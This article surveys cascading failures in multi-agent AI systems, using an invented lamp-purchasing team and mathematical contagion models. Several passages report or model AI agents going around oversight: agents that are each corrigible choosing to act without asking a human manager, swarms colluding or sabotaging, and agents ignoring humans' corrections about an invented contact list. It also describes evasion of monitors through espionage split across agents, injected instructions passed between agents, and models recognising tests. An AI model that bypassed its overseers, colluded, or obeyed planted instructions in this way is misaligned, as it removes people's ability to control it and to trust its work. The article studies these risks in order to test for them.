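# Cascading failures among interacting AI agents: how they are tested, simulated and visualised

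## What a cascade among AI agents is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, memory and messages. When several agents work on the same task, one agent's output becomes part of the next one's input, so errors can pass from agent to agent. A cascade is a chain of failures in which one agent's fault causes faults in others. It starts with a seed fault, which may be an ordinary mistake, a message that an attacker planted, or a breakdown.

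Definitions of an agent vary a little. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, requires an agent to work in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes what happened, and repeats. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) instead lists four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. The difference matters less for cascades than it might seem, because a one-shot model call in the middle of a chain can pass on a wrong number just as a full agent can.

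Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one containing at least two agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The link between them can be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that both can write to. Two copies of the same program count as two agents because each works from its own context, which is the text the model is given when it produces its next output.

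The communication graph is the map of these links. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output enters the second's context, and they work out the arrows from the system's message logs. A hub is an agent that much of the group's communication passes through. The shape of the graph affects how far an error spreads, but no shape is simply safe. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out that dense connections speed up both coordination and the spread of errors, while sparse connections slow errors down but also make them harder for the group to correct.

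### An order for 4,000 lamps

An invented company sells desk lamps and leaves its purchasing to three agents. A forecasting agent estimates next month's sales, an ordering agent places the order with a supplier, and a payment agent pays the invoice. The communication graph is a line with two arrows. Customers will buy about 400 lamps, but the forecasting agent estimates 4,000.

The ordering agent orders 4,000 lamps, which matches the forecast. The supplier sends an invoice for 4,000 lamps, which matches the order, so the payment agent pays it. The company now owns nine months' worth of lamps that it doesn't need. The ordering and payment agents both did what their designers wanted, and both would pass a test that checked only whether orders match forecasts and payments match orders.

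Xie and colleagues count the error as having reached an agent when the agent adopts the false claim. An agent adopts the claim if its output states or logically implies it, or if its output relies on it, so that the conclusion or action would no longer hold if someone removed the claim from the agent's context. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it, for example by writing "the forecast says 4,000, which can't be right", has not adopted it.

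By this test the ordering agent has clearly adopted the forecast, but the payment agent is a less obvious case. If the order includes its justification ("4,000 units, to cover expected demand"), the payment agent relies on the false claim too. If the order contains only a quantity and a price, the forecast never enters the payment agent's context. The payment agent sends the money in both cases. So a cascade can continue after the false claim that started it has stopped spreading, and someone who searches the logs only for that claim may miss the harmful payment.

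The forecast can also be false in two ways. Xie and colleagues separate factuality errors, which contradict the facts or whatever reference the task uses, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or go beyond the evidence the agent had. If the sales records show 400 and the forecasting agent writes 4,000, it has made both errors. If a clerk typed 4,000 into the records instead of 400 and the agent repeats it, the forecast is false but faithful to the evidence, so checking it against the agent's sources won't reveal the error.

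### Four routes of spread

The lamp order shows the simplest route, in which **a false claim is reused as fact**. Reid and colleagues observe that an error that would stay isolated in a single-agent system can set off an unnoticed chain of errors in a group, often with wider consequences at each step. In the example, a wrong number leads to a wrong contract and then a wrong payment, each harder to reverse than the last.

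A false claim can spread among agents even without a message stating it. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that later found the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

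**An instruction passed on** can cause a cascade even when the forecast is correct. Suppose the forecasting agent copies a line from a supplier's web page, "urgent, skip the approval step", into its report. The ordering agent copies the line into the order, and the payment agent obeys it. Bisconti and colleagues call it prompt infection when a directive in one model's output becomes valid input for the next because the receiving agent treats the text as authoritative. A fact-checker between the agents would be of little use, since "skip the approval step" is neither true nor false. The payment agent needs to check whether anyone with the authority to waive approval has done so. Reid and colleagues describe the related "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent without a permission gets one that has it to act on its behalf. In this example, the forecasting agent can't make payments, but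 an instruction in its report can reach the payment agent through the ordering agent.

Instructions can become distorted as agents pass them on, even when no one is malicious. For example, a manager asks for lamps to stay in stock, the forecasting agent turns this into "never run out", and the ordering agent turns that into "order the maximum". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that such chains of delegation can distort both the goals and the information they transmit.

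**Imitation of peers** can lead agents to abandon a correct answer. Suppose the company runs three forecasting agents that discuss their estimates before settling on one. Two start at 400, the correct figure, and one at 4,000. After a round of discussion, one of the two switches to 4,000, and after another round so does the other. The ordering agent, by contrast, had no estimate of its own to abandon. Reid and colleagues trace this tendency to training that makes models agreeable towards users, which in a group leads them to defer to whatever the others seem to think. Each agent that switches adds to the pressure on the rest. Xie and colleagues call the result false consensus only if the share of agents holding the false claim passes a set threshold and stays there for several rounds.

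The remaining route is **overload of a shared resource**, which can spread failure without any later agent adopting a false claim. Say the ordering agent splits the 4,000 lamps into a hundred small purchase orders that each need a signature from the same human reviewer. The reviewer, who normally sees ten orders a day, starts approving by reflex and signs a bad order from an unrelated department. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and attribute it to over-trust in automated output and fatigue from repeated approval requests. A supplier's ordering system could be overloaded in a similar way if it slows down, agents resend the requests that timed out, and the resent requests slow it down further. A model that tracks one false claim from agent to agent, as the model of Xie and colleagues does, would not capture the failure at the other department, although the seed fault is the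 same forecast.

### Common-cause failure

Several agents can also fail together without passing errors to one another. This is common-cause failure, and it comes from a shared model, input or resource. Suppose all three purchasing agents look up expected demand in the same database, where the clerk has typed 4,000. The forecast and the order are both wrong, and the payment agent finds no problem because it checks the order against that database. An observer would see the same wrong number in the same three places as before. It would also appear in the same sequence, because that is the sequence in which the agents act, so the error would seem to have passed from one agent to the next even though each agent read it separately from the database.

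Agents that share a model can also make the same error without sharing a database. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So if three forecasting agents agree on 4,000, they may have persuaded each other, or each may have reached that figure without communicating.

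*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much the difference can matter. The researchers built teams of agents on three Qwen models of different sizes, in six arrangements including a sequence, a debate and a vote, and gave them questions that required combining facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when a factual error was inserted for every agent that read the shared task, and by about 2 to 4 points when it was inserted for a single agent.

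In these experiments, the large collapses came from an error in the agents' common input, while an error that had to spread from one agent mostly didn't make the whole team fail. So when a team of agents that talk to each other fails, their communication isn't necessarily the cause. The results don't show that spread is a minor problem, however. Part of the gap comes from the experiments' design, because an error in the common input reached more agents directly, and a wrong answer to a quiz question can't trigger a payment.

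The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Checking what the forecasting agent passes to the ordering agent can stop a cascade, but it doesn't fix errors in a database that both agents use. Using models from different developers reduces shared blind spots, but the imaginary list still spread in the AI Village, where the agents came from different companies. The two kinds of failure can also combine, because an agent built on the same model as its neighbour has the same blind spots and is more likely to accept its neighbour's mistakes.

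The natural way to find where an error came from is a counterfactual run, which repeats a run from the same state with one thing changed. If an ordering agent ordered 4,000 lamps instead of 400, the counterfactual run could give it a forecast of 400 and change nothing else. The error came through the forecast if the agent now orders 400 lamps, and has another source if it still orders 4,000.

### Where the concern comes from

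People worried about cascades long before language models. When a line in a power grid fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines. If that pushes one of them past its capacity, it fails too and leaves an even larger load for the rest. In the Italian blackout of 2003, the loss of power also disrupted the communication network, which made the grid harder to manage. Similarly, a bank that can't pay what it owes damages the banks that lent to it, and some of those may then fail to pay others. Economists call this systemic risk, and they attribute it to the connections between banks as much as to any one bank's weakness.

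In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report by Hammond and colleagues that applied this thinking to advanced AI agents. It discusses cascades mainly under two headings. "Network effects" covers errors that spread through a network, changes in who is connected to whom, and correlated failures among agents built on similar models. "Destabilising dynamics" covers systems whose members keep adapting to each other, with feedback loops as the leading example. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make the old problems worse for three reasons. Software agents are easy to copy, so networks can grow larger. They also act faster than people, and they can work with many more kinds of partner, so the connections become denser.

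They tested error propagation in a small experiment of their own, in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, even though no attacker was involved. The model is now old, and instructions such as "rewrite this for teenagers" are likely to make it drop details. The result is also closer to gradual degradation than to a cascade with one identifiable starting error.

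Hammond and colleagues' main precedent for feedback loops is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to each other's trades. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Hammond and colleagues add in a footnote that synchronisation can also cause trouble in cases like this, when many programs with similar strategies react to the same signal by selling at the same moment. That would be common-cause failure, so the standard example of a cascade among machines may be only partly a cascade.

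The paper acknowledges that much of this is extrapolation. Most work on destabilising dynamics had used small abstract games and simple learning programs, and the paper reports no known case of chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time. Security practitioners have still taken up the subject. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of security risks from an open community project, has a separate entry for cascading failures, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute included them among its hazards in July 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes Tiberio Caetano, a co-author of the Australian framework: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

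Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected their agents. Coding tools were an exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Office agents could also interact unintentionally through shared documents and calendars. Customer-service systems that did chain agents together usually had one active at a time and gave it the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The lamp seller's purchasing team is therefore somewhat ahead of ordinary practice, though it needs no unusual technology.

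### Hostile tests, drawings and forecasts

An adversarial simulation tests how a group responds when some participants or inputs are made hostile. For the lamp company, a tester might play a supplier who hides an instruction in a product page, or might take over the forecasting agent and have it argue for 4,000. Hammond and colleagues called for such tests on groups of agents in 2025, when, as far as they knew, security testing of the leading models covered only individual systems. Because the tester picks the seed fault for its effect, the results indicate how badly things can go in a deliberate attack, but not how often an ordinary forecasting error would end in a payment.

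Answering that question means simulating the cascade's outcomes, by running the purchasing team, or a model of it, many times to estimate how often the money is spent and how much. Visualising a cascade means reconstructing how one fault spread: which agent first wrote 4,000, which agents relied on it, and which message or file carried it to them. It is possible to know how often bad orders happen without knowing how the fault spread in a particular one, and vice versa.

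## Why cascades are hard to test for

The lamp company could test each agent in its purchasing team separately. It could ask the forecasting agent to predict a few hundred past months, then give the ordering agent a few hundred forecasts and the payment agent a few hundred invoices. These tests would be worth doing, but even if all three agents passed, the company still wouldn't know how often a bad forecast leads to a bad payment. Testing the whole team together would help answer that question, but it has its own difficulties.

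### Safe agents can make an unsafe group

A group of agents can lack a safety property that each agent has on its own. The clearest proof concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans oversee it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible alone can stop being corrigible together, even if nobody attacks them and none of them malfunctions.

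The model starts with one agent, which can act, ask a human for approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows u, while the agent has only an estimate. Asking is useful because the human tends to block the action if u is negative. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, approving with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/h)), so the larger h is, the closer the decision is to a coin toss. An agent that is confident enough therefore prefers not to ask. If its estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible, meaning it prefers to ask, exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2h and σ²/2h. With σ and h both equal to 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

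Now suppose a firm has two agents that each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the firm earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ and h still at 1. Since 0.48 is within the limit, each agent would ask the manager if the other campaign had already been scrapped. The table gives what the agents expect the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate first.

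| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents ask, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching instead (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). Both launching is the only combination of choices in which neither agent gains by changing its own. Agent 1 expects this result to lose money, but it launches because asking looks worse, since the manager might then run only agent 2's campaign.

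The result doesn't depend on how narrowly these agents passed the single-agent test, at 0.48 against a limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the other agent acts, the difference an agent's own action makes to the total must meet the single-agent condition. Under that rule, both agents launching their campaigns is a stable outcome whenever each is more than 0.3 optimistic about its own campaign and equally pessimistic about the other. This includes agents at 0.35, which would be well within the limit if tested alone.

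By the same rule, testing agents singly is enough when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, because the difference one agent makes then doesn't depend on the other. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case individual corrigibility is necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility, with any number of agents. Two agents that buy lamps and printer paper from separate budgets would come close to this. But even a small interaction between the actions can make individual tests insufficient. An agent with an estimate of 0.4 passes alone, but if the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15, its effective estimate is 0.55 and it fails.

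The agents in the main analysis are very different from language models. They choose at the same moment, can't communicate and don't learn, so the theorem doesn't show how often real agents would bypass a manager. In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example that is more troubling for testers. Two nations' cyber-defence agents earn 6 each if both wait for their governments and 3 each if both act immediately, and the paper shows that both outcomes are stable. Which one occurs depends on what each agent expects the other to do. If each agent happened to expect the other to wait during a test, the test would go well and would not reveal the worse outcome.

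Properties other than corrigibility can also fail this way. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson adds that a group can be harder to monitor than its members and can have dangerous capabilities that no member has.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six failure modes for "governed" systems, where one organisation configures and deploys every agent. Three of them appeared in the lamp order. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistakes spread to others. In conformity bias, agents imitate their peers. Monoculture collapse is common-cause failure among agents that run on similar models.

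The other three are easier to miss. Inter-agent communication failures include lost details and misreadings, as when the ordering agent takes "400" to mean 400 boxes of ten. Deficient theory of mind means an agent has wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants. For example, the forecasting agent might assume the ordering agent knows that last month's sales included a one-off hotel order, and so not mention it. Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue goals that are sensible individually but produce a bad result together. For example, the ordering agent buys in bulk to get a low price, the payment agent delays payment to protect the company's cash, and the supplier stops delivering, although an examiner who looked at either agent alone would find no fault.

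### Too many cases and too few runs

Suppose a team has 10 agents that each take 20 steps, and a tester wants to try 5 types of fault at every step. Planting one fault at a time takes 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 tests. Planting two at a time takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500, and three at a time takes more than 166 million. If each test takes a minute, testing all the pairs on one machine would take almost a year.

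Pairs of faults need testing because a safeguard may stop either fault alone. Suppose the lamp company blocks any order above $50,000, and an agent mistakenly writes the limit into a shared settings file as $500,000. The wrong limit does no harm while orders are small, and the correct limit would block a mistaken order for 4,000 lamps. The company spends the money only if both faults occur, so the team's system could pass all 1,000 single-fault tests and still have this weakness.

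A tester can use the communication graph to discard many pairs of faults, since two faults that never reach the same agent or resource are unlikely to combine. But the graph has to be complete. In the AI Village, an imaginary contact list spread partly through the name of an empty file, and a graph built only from messages would omit that file. The count of 1,000 is also too low, because "wrong number" covers both 401 and 4,000, and an agent might accept one and question the other.

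The tester also has to guess which faults real agents will produce. Anderson mentions a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues examined how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risks easy to mitigate for now. Anderson suggests the finding may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would emerge and catch on in a real swarm.

Running the team on ordinary work avoids the guessing, but cascades may then be too rare to show up. If 300 runs produce no cascade, the upper limit on the true rate is still about 1% at 95% confidence, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean runs about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). In a system that does 10,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 cascades a day. The true rate could also be zero. Lowering the upper limit to one cascade a day would take about 30,000 clean runs, and the result would hold only if the tests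 resembled real work.

Planting faults reduces this problem. Suppose forecasting errors naturally occur in 1% of tasks, and none of 300 planted errors leads to a bad payment. By the same calculation, fewer than about 1% of errors end in a bad payment, so the overall rate is below about 1% of 1% of tasks, or one bad payment a day in the same system. This limit is a hundred times lower than the same number of runs would give without planted errors. The estimate depends on knowing how often natural errors occur, and on agents treating a planted error as they would a real one.

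### Checkers that miss the same errors

Companies often deal with rare errors by adding checkers. Suppose three agents review every order and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad orders, or one in 1,000. If they all miss the same orders, the second and third agents catch nothing the first missed, and 100 in 1,000 get through.

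Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose all three checkers miss the same 5% of bad orders, and their other misses are independent. Each checker still misses 10% overall, but together they miss slightly more than 5%, about fifty times as many as fully independent checkers would. Adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot would hardly lower that figure.

Testing the checkers one at a time can't distinguish these situations, because every checker catches 90% in all of them. The company has to give all three the same bad orders and count how many get past all of them. It can't rely on its live records, since an error that every checker misses may never be recorded as an error.

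Checkers' failures can overlap when they share a database or a model, as in any common-cause failure. In simulations, copies of one model often act alike. Checkers can also influence each other: if the second sees that the first has approved an order, conformity bias may lead it to approve the order too. The company can prevent this by hiding the first verdict.

Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, and ideally from a different model family. Using a different model is already common, according to Anderson, but using a different family is not. Anderson's reason is that agents can go wrong together without having a lasting hidden goal. Something in a shared environment, such as a company's codebase or a popular website, might set off the same misbehaviour in every copy of a model that reads it, and a monitor running on that model might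 be affected too. A monitor from a different family is less likely to be affected, but it isn't guaranteed to be independent, since the models in Kim and colleagues' study often agreed on the same wrong answer.

### The same test can end differently

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent can reject a false forecast in one run and accept it in the next. An agent that rejects it 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three tests in a row. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (consistent success over repeated trials). They add that models are sensitive to small changes in wording and can lose track of a task as the context grows. If each of the 1,000 single-fault tests needs ten runs to allow for this variation, the total rises to 10,000 runs.

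Randomness also complicates counterfactual runs. If the ordering agent orders 400 lamps after the tester corrects the forecast, the correction may have changed the order, or the agent may have given a different answer by chance. The tester has to run the system many times with and without the correction and compare how often each version ends in a bad order.

A cascade can also depend on the agents' history. Suppose a hotel really did buy 4,000 lamps last spring, and the ordering agent saved a note that unusually large forecasts had turned out fine. A test that starts with an empty memory will miss the effect of that note. In a team, the relevant history includes every agent's memory, the shared files, and the sequence in which the agents wrote to them. A tester can copy all of this from the live system, but the copy will be out of date by next week because the agents will have written more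 notes.

### Agents that belong to someone else

So far the lamp company has owned every agent. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

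Testing gets harder the further a system is from having all its agents under one organisation's control. If the supplier uses a sales agent, the lamp company can send it messages and read the replies, but normally can't see the agent's instructions or memory, return it to an earlier state, or insert a fault into it. The lamp company may not even know which model the agent runs on, so it can't tell whether the two companies' agents share the same weaknesses. It can test its own agents against a stand-in for the supplier's agent, but the stand-in is based on a guess about how the real one behaves.

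Companies in a marketplace could agree to give each other test versions of their agents, but they have reasons not to. For example, a buyer could use a realistic copy of a sales agent to find the lowest price it would accept. In open settings there is nobody to make such an agreement with, and Reid and colleagues expect some failures there to appear only at the scale of a whole population of agents.

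### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

A high pass rate on single-fault tests can mean very little against an attacker, even if it would be excellent against accidents. Ordinary errors occur more or less at random, while an attacker looks for the weak point. If a team of agents passes 999 of the 1,000 tests and a random fault is equally likely to be any of those tested, the fault has a 0.1% chance of being the one the team fails. An attacker who finds that fault can use it every time, and can look for others after the company fixes it.

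Attackers can also divide a harmful task among several agents so that none of them sees anything wrong. Anderson describes how a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitors fail against this kind of attack if they examine each agent's actions separately. As far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring protocols examine agents separately.

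Training can produce a similar adaptation without an attacker. If agents earn more reward by colluding, and an automated grader penalises the collusion it detects, training may favour collusion the grader misses. Anderson therefore doubts that adding another grader would solve the problem.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its own case that models may have this awareness more often than the company believes. Tests of teams may be especially prone to this problem, because an invented company with a mock supplier and an unusually tidy database doesn't look much like a real business. A single agent that notices could also change how the whole team behaves, for example if the forecasting agent writes "this appears to be an exercise" in a report that the ordering agent reads.

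### What developers test

AI developers describe many of their safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Anderson found in August 2026 that the cards contained very little about groups of agents. The only examples Anderson names are some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the company behind the benchmark, describes Arena as a competition between agents that each run a simulated vending-machine business. Runs last 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks Petersson lists.

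Anderson's count is slightly too low. According to Natural 20's newsletter summary *mythos 5 just got released*, the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports a score for a team of agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The team scored 93.3%, better than any single-agent version. The Opus 5 card also lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities Anthropic tested. Both tests measure how much a team can achieve, so a team could do very well on them and still pass a planted error to the payment agent.

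Later cards show signs of change. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Some of the incidents that Anderson discusses fit that description and involved agents coordinating without permission. However, the higher rating reflects a change in the company's judgement rather than a new test. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 goes further, as its alignment assessment appears to deal with swarms in some form. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) gives one section of that assessment the heading "The Anti-Swarm".

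These later examples all come from one developer, so they don't show that other developers have changed their practice. Cards also don't include everything a developer tries. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on swarms of Claude agents that produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad outcomes for a group. But a company deciding whether to connect its purchasing agents needs to know how often a model adopts another agent's false claim, and neither a web-search score nor a vending-machine contest measures that.

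### How far single-agent reliability helps

Testing and improving agents one at a time can still help, because a cascade of false claims needs a seed fault and then agents that adopt it, and better agents can reduce both. The gains multiply along a chain. If a false claim has to get past three agents, halving each one's chance of accepting it cuts the chance of it passing all three to an eighth of what it was.

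Such tests don't always require a real team either. A tester can write a fake forecast of 4,000, put it next to sales records showing 400, and see whether the ordering agent objects. Some group results are also close to what you would expect from single agents. Anderson reports that in Anthropic's experiments, coordinated swarms found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working independently, after adjusting for the amount of text the models processed. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where acting in parallel gives defenders less time to respond.

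The argument is weaker than it looks because "reliable" can mean either making few errors or catching the errors in what other agents send. The lamp company's ordering agent is reliable only in the first sense, and reducing its own errors further would not slow the spread. The company would have to train and test it to question its inputs, and an agent that questions too much will also delay good orders.

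Even a sceptical agent can check only what it can see, so it would miss the clerk's typing error in the sales records. The two advertising agents each made the best choice they could given their estimates, so neither was careless. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues, which found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent using the same model. Anderson accepts that a single-agent test might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour, but points out that it can't show how a larger swarm would develop or what it could do.

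## Mathematical models of cascades

The lamp company can't test every combination of faults, but it can calculate the effects of many of them. A mathematical model of a cascade replaces each agent with a short rule for when it changes state, for example by adopting a false forecast. A computer can easily apply the rule to thousands of agents and repeat the run thousands of times. But the results are only as good as the rule, and researchers wrote most of the existing rules to describe people, power stations and banks.

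### Four rules for how failure spreads

The independent cascade model is the simplest. An agent that adopts a false claim gets one chance to pass it to each agent that reads its output. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, regardless of what happens on other links. The model suits false claims that agents reuse as fact, such as the forecast of 4,000 lamps, because a single message can be enough to mislead the reader.

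The main quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of new adopters that each adopter produces. If an agent's output goes to ten others and each accepts the claim with probability 0.05, the ratio is 0.5, and the cascade reaches about two agents in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If the probability is 0.2, the ratio is 2, and the claim can reach most of a large group.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this model to fleets of AI agents. In it, b is the branching ratio and S is the share of agents that a large outbreak finally reaches. On a random graph, an agent has on average bS links that would bring it the error, and the chance that it has none is e^(−bS), so S = 1 − e^(−bS). If b is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. If b is 2, S is about 0.80, and about one seed fault in five still dies out early. In simulations with 4,000 agents,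 outbreak sizes above the threshold differed from this formula's predictions by 0.005 on average.

Splitting the group into four isolated blocks would cut the largest outbreak from a single seed to about 20% of all agents. However, Nagaraj and Lee point out that harm can spread through technical links, such as a shared tool or password, or through persuasion, when an attacker uses one compromised agent to talk another into acting. If an agent reached by either route can pass the harm on by both, the two branching ratios add up. A fleet with a ratio of 0.8 on its technical links is below the threshold of 1, but adding 0.4 from persuasion brings the total to 1.2, and in the model an outbreak then reaches 31% of the fleet. Dividing only the technical network doesn't contain the outbreak if the ratio for persuasion alone is above 1.

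Agents that imitate their peers need a different rule, because they respond to how many of the others agree. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each agent a threshold between 0 and 1. An agent adopts the new state once at least that fraction of its neighbours have adopted it, and never goes back. Suppose three forecasting agents read each other's estimates, and one estimates 4,000. If the other two have thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, the agent at 0.5 switches to 4,000 because one of its two neighbours already holds that figure. The agent at 0.8 then sees 4,000 from both neighbours and switches too. If both thresholds had been 0.8, neither agent would have switched.

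Under this rule, extra links can protect a group from cascades. An agent with a threshold of 0.18 switches if one of its five neighbours has switched (1/5 = 0.20), but not if one of six has (1/6 ≈ 0.17). Watts argues that a small seed can set off a very large cascade only if the agents that a single neighbour can switch form a connected cluster across the network. Very sparse networks have too few links to form such a cluster, and in very dense networks almost no agent switches because of one neighbour.

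When a network is almost too dense for cascades to spread, large cascades are rare but can reach every agent. In 1,000 simulated trials with about six neighbours per agent, only one seed set off a large cascade, and it spread to the entire network. At that rate, a tester who ran 300 trials would have about a 74% chance of seeing no large cascade.

Watts also found that a network becomes more vulnerable when its members' thresholds vary more. This complicates the advice to use models from different developers, because a few very credulous agents in the mix could make it easier for imitation to start.

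Whether an agent is overloaded depends on its load and capacity, regardless of what it believes. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, define a node's load as the number of shortest routes that pass through it and set its capacity at (1 + α) times its normal load, so α = 0.2 gives a capacity 20% above normal load. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the calculation repeats until no more nodes fail. In a simplified example, four reviewers each sign ten orders a day and can handle twelve. If one falls ill, the other three get about 13.3 orders each and are overloaded. They could handle the extra orders if each had a capacity of fourteen.

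Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. With 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, while removing a random node usually did little. When every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. A team of agents that sends most of its traffic through one coordinator has the uneven load that makes a collapse possible. The model somewhat understates the risk in agent systems, because agents that resend timed-out requests add load instead of just moving it, and an overloaded human reviewer may keep working and approve everything.

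The remaining rule, from Eisenberg and Noe's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), covers firms that owe each other money. Each firm pays its debts in full if it can, using what it has and what other firms pay it. If it can't, it divides all of that among its creditors in proportion to their claims. This fits agents that trade for separate companies, where one agent's failure to pay or deliver can leave the next unable to meet its own commitments.

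Suppose the lamp company owes its supplier $100,000 but has only $40,000. The supplier has $20,000 of its own and owes a factory $80,000. The factory has $30,000 and owes $70,000 in wages. The lamp company pays the supplier $40,000, so the supplier now has $60,000 and pays all of it to the factory. The factory then has $90,000 and can pay its wages in full, so the cascade stops after two defaults.

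The calculation is harder when the debts form a loop, because each firm's payment depends on all the others. Eisenberg and Noe prove that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) still calls their model the canonical framework.

In this model, losses can shrink as they pass from one company to the next. The lamp company's missing $60,000 left the factory only $20,000 short, because the supplier's expected $40,000 surplus absorbed the rest. The error in a false forecast isn't limited in this way, because ten agents can copy the forecast and each will have the whole error.

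### From one message to a growth condition

Xie and colleagues adapted the independent cascade model to teams that exchange messages over several rounds. In their version, the propagation probability β is the chance that a given recipient adopts another agent's false claim in one round, and the recovery rate δ is the chance per round that an agent drops a false claim it has adopted. The model calculates sᵢ(t), the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, rather than following individual runs. The average of these probabilities over the team is the error coverage S(t).

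Suppose an ordering agent reads the output of two forecasting agents. Each forecaster holds the false claim with probability 0.5, and β is 0.1. The chance that a given forecaster holds the claim and passes it on is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the chance that it doesn't is 0.95. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. That leaves a chance of 0.0975 that at least one does. In general, the chance that agent i's neighbours pass on the error is

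fᵢ(t) = 1 − (1 − βs₁(t)) × (1 − βs₂(t)) × …

with one bracket for each agent whose output agent i reads. The update rule for each round is then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

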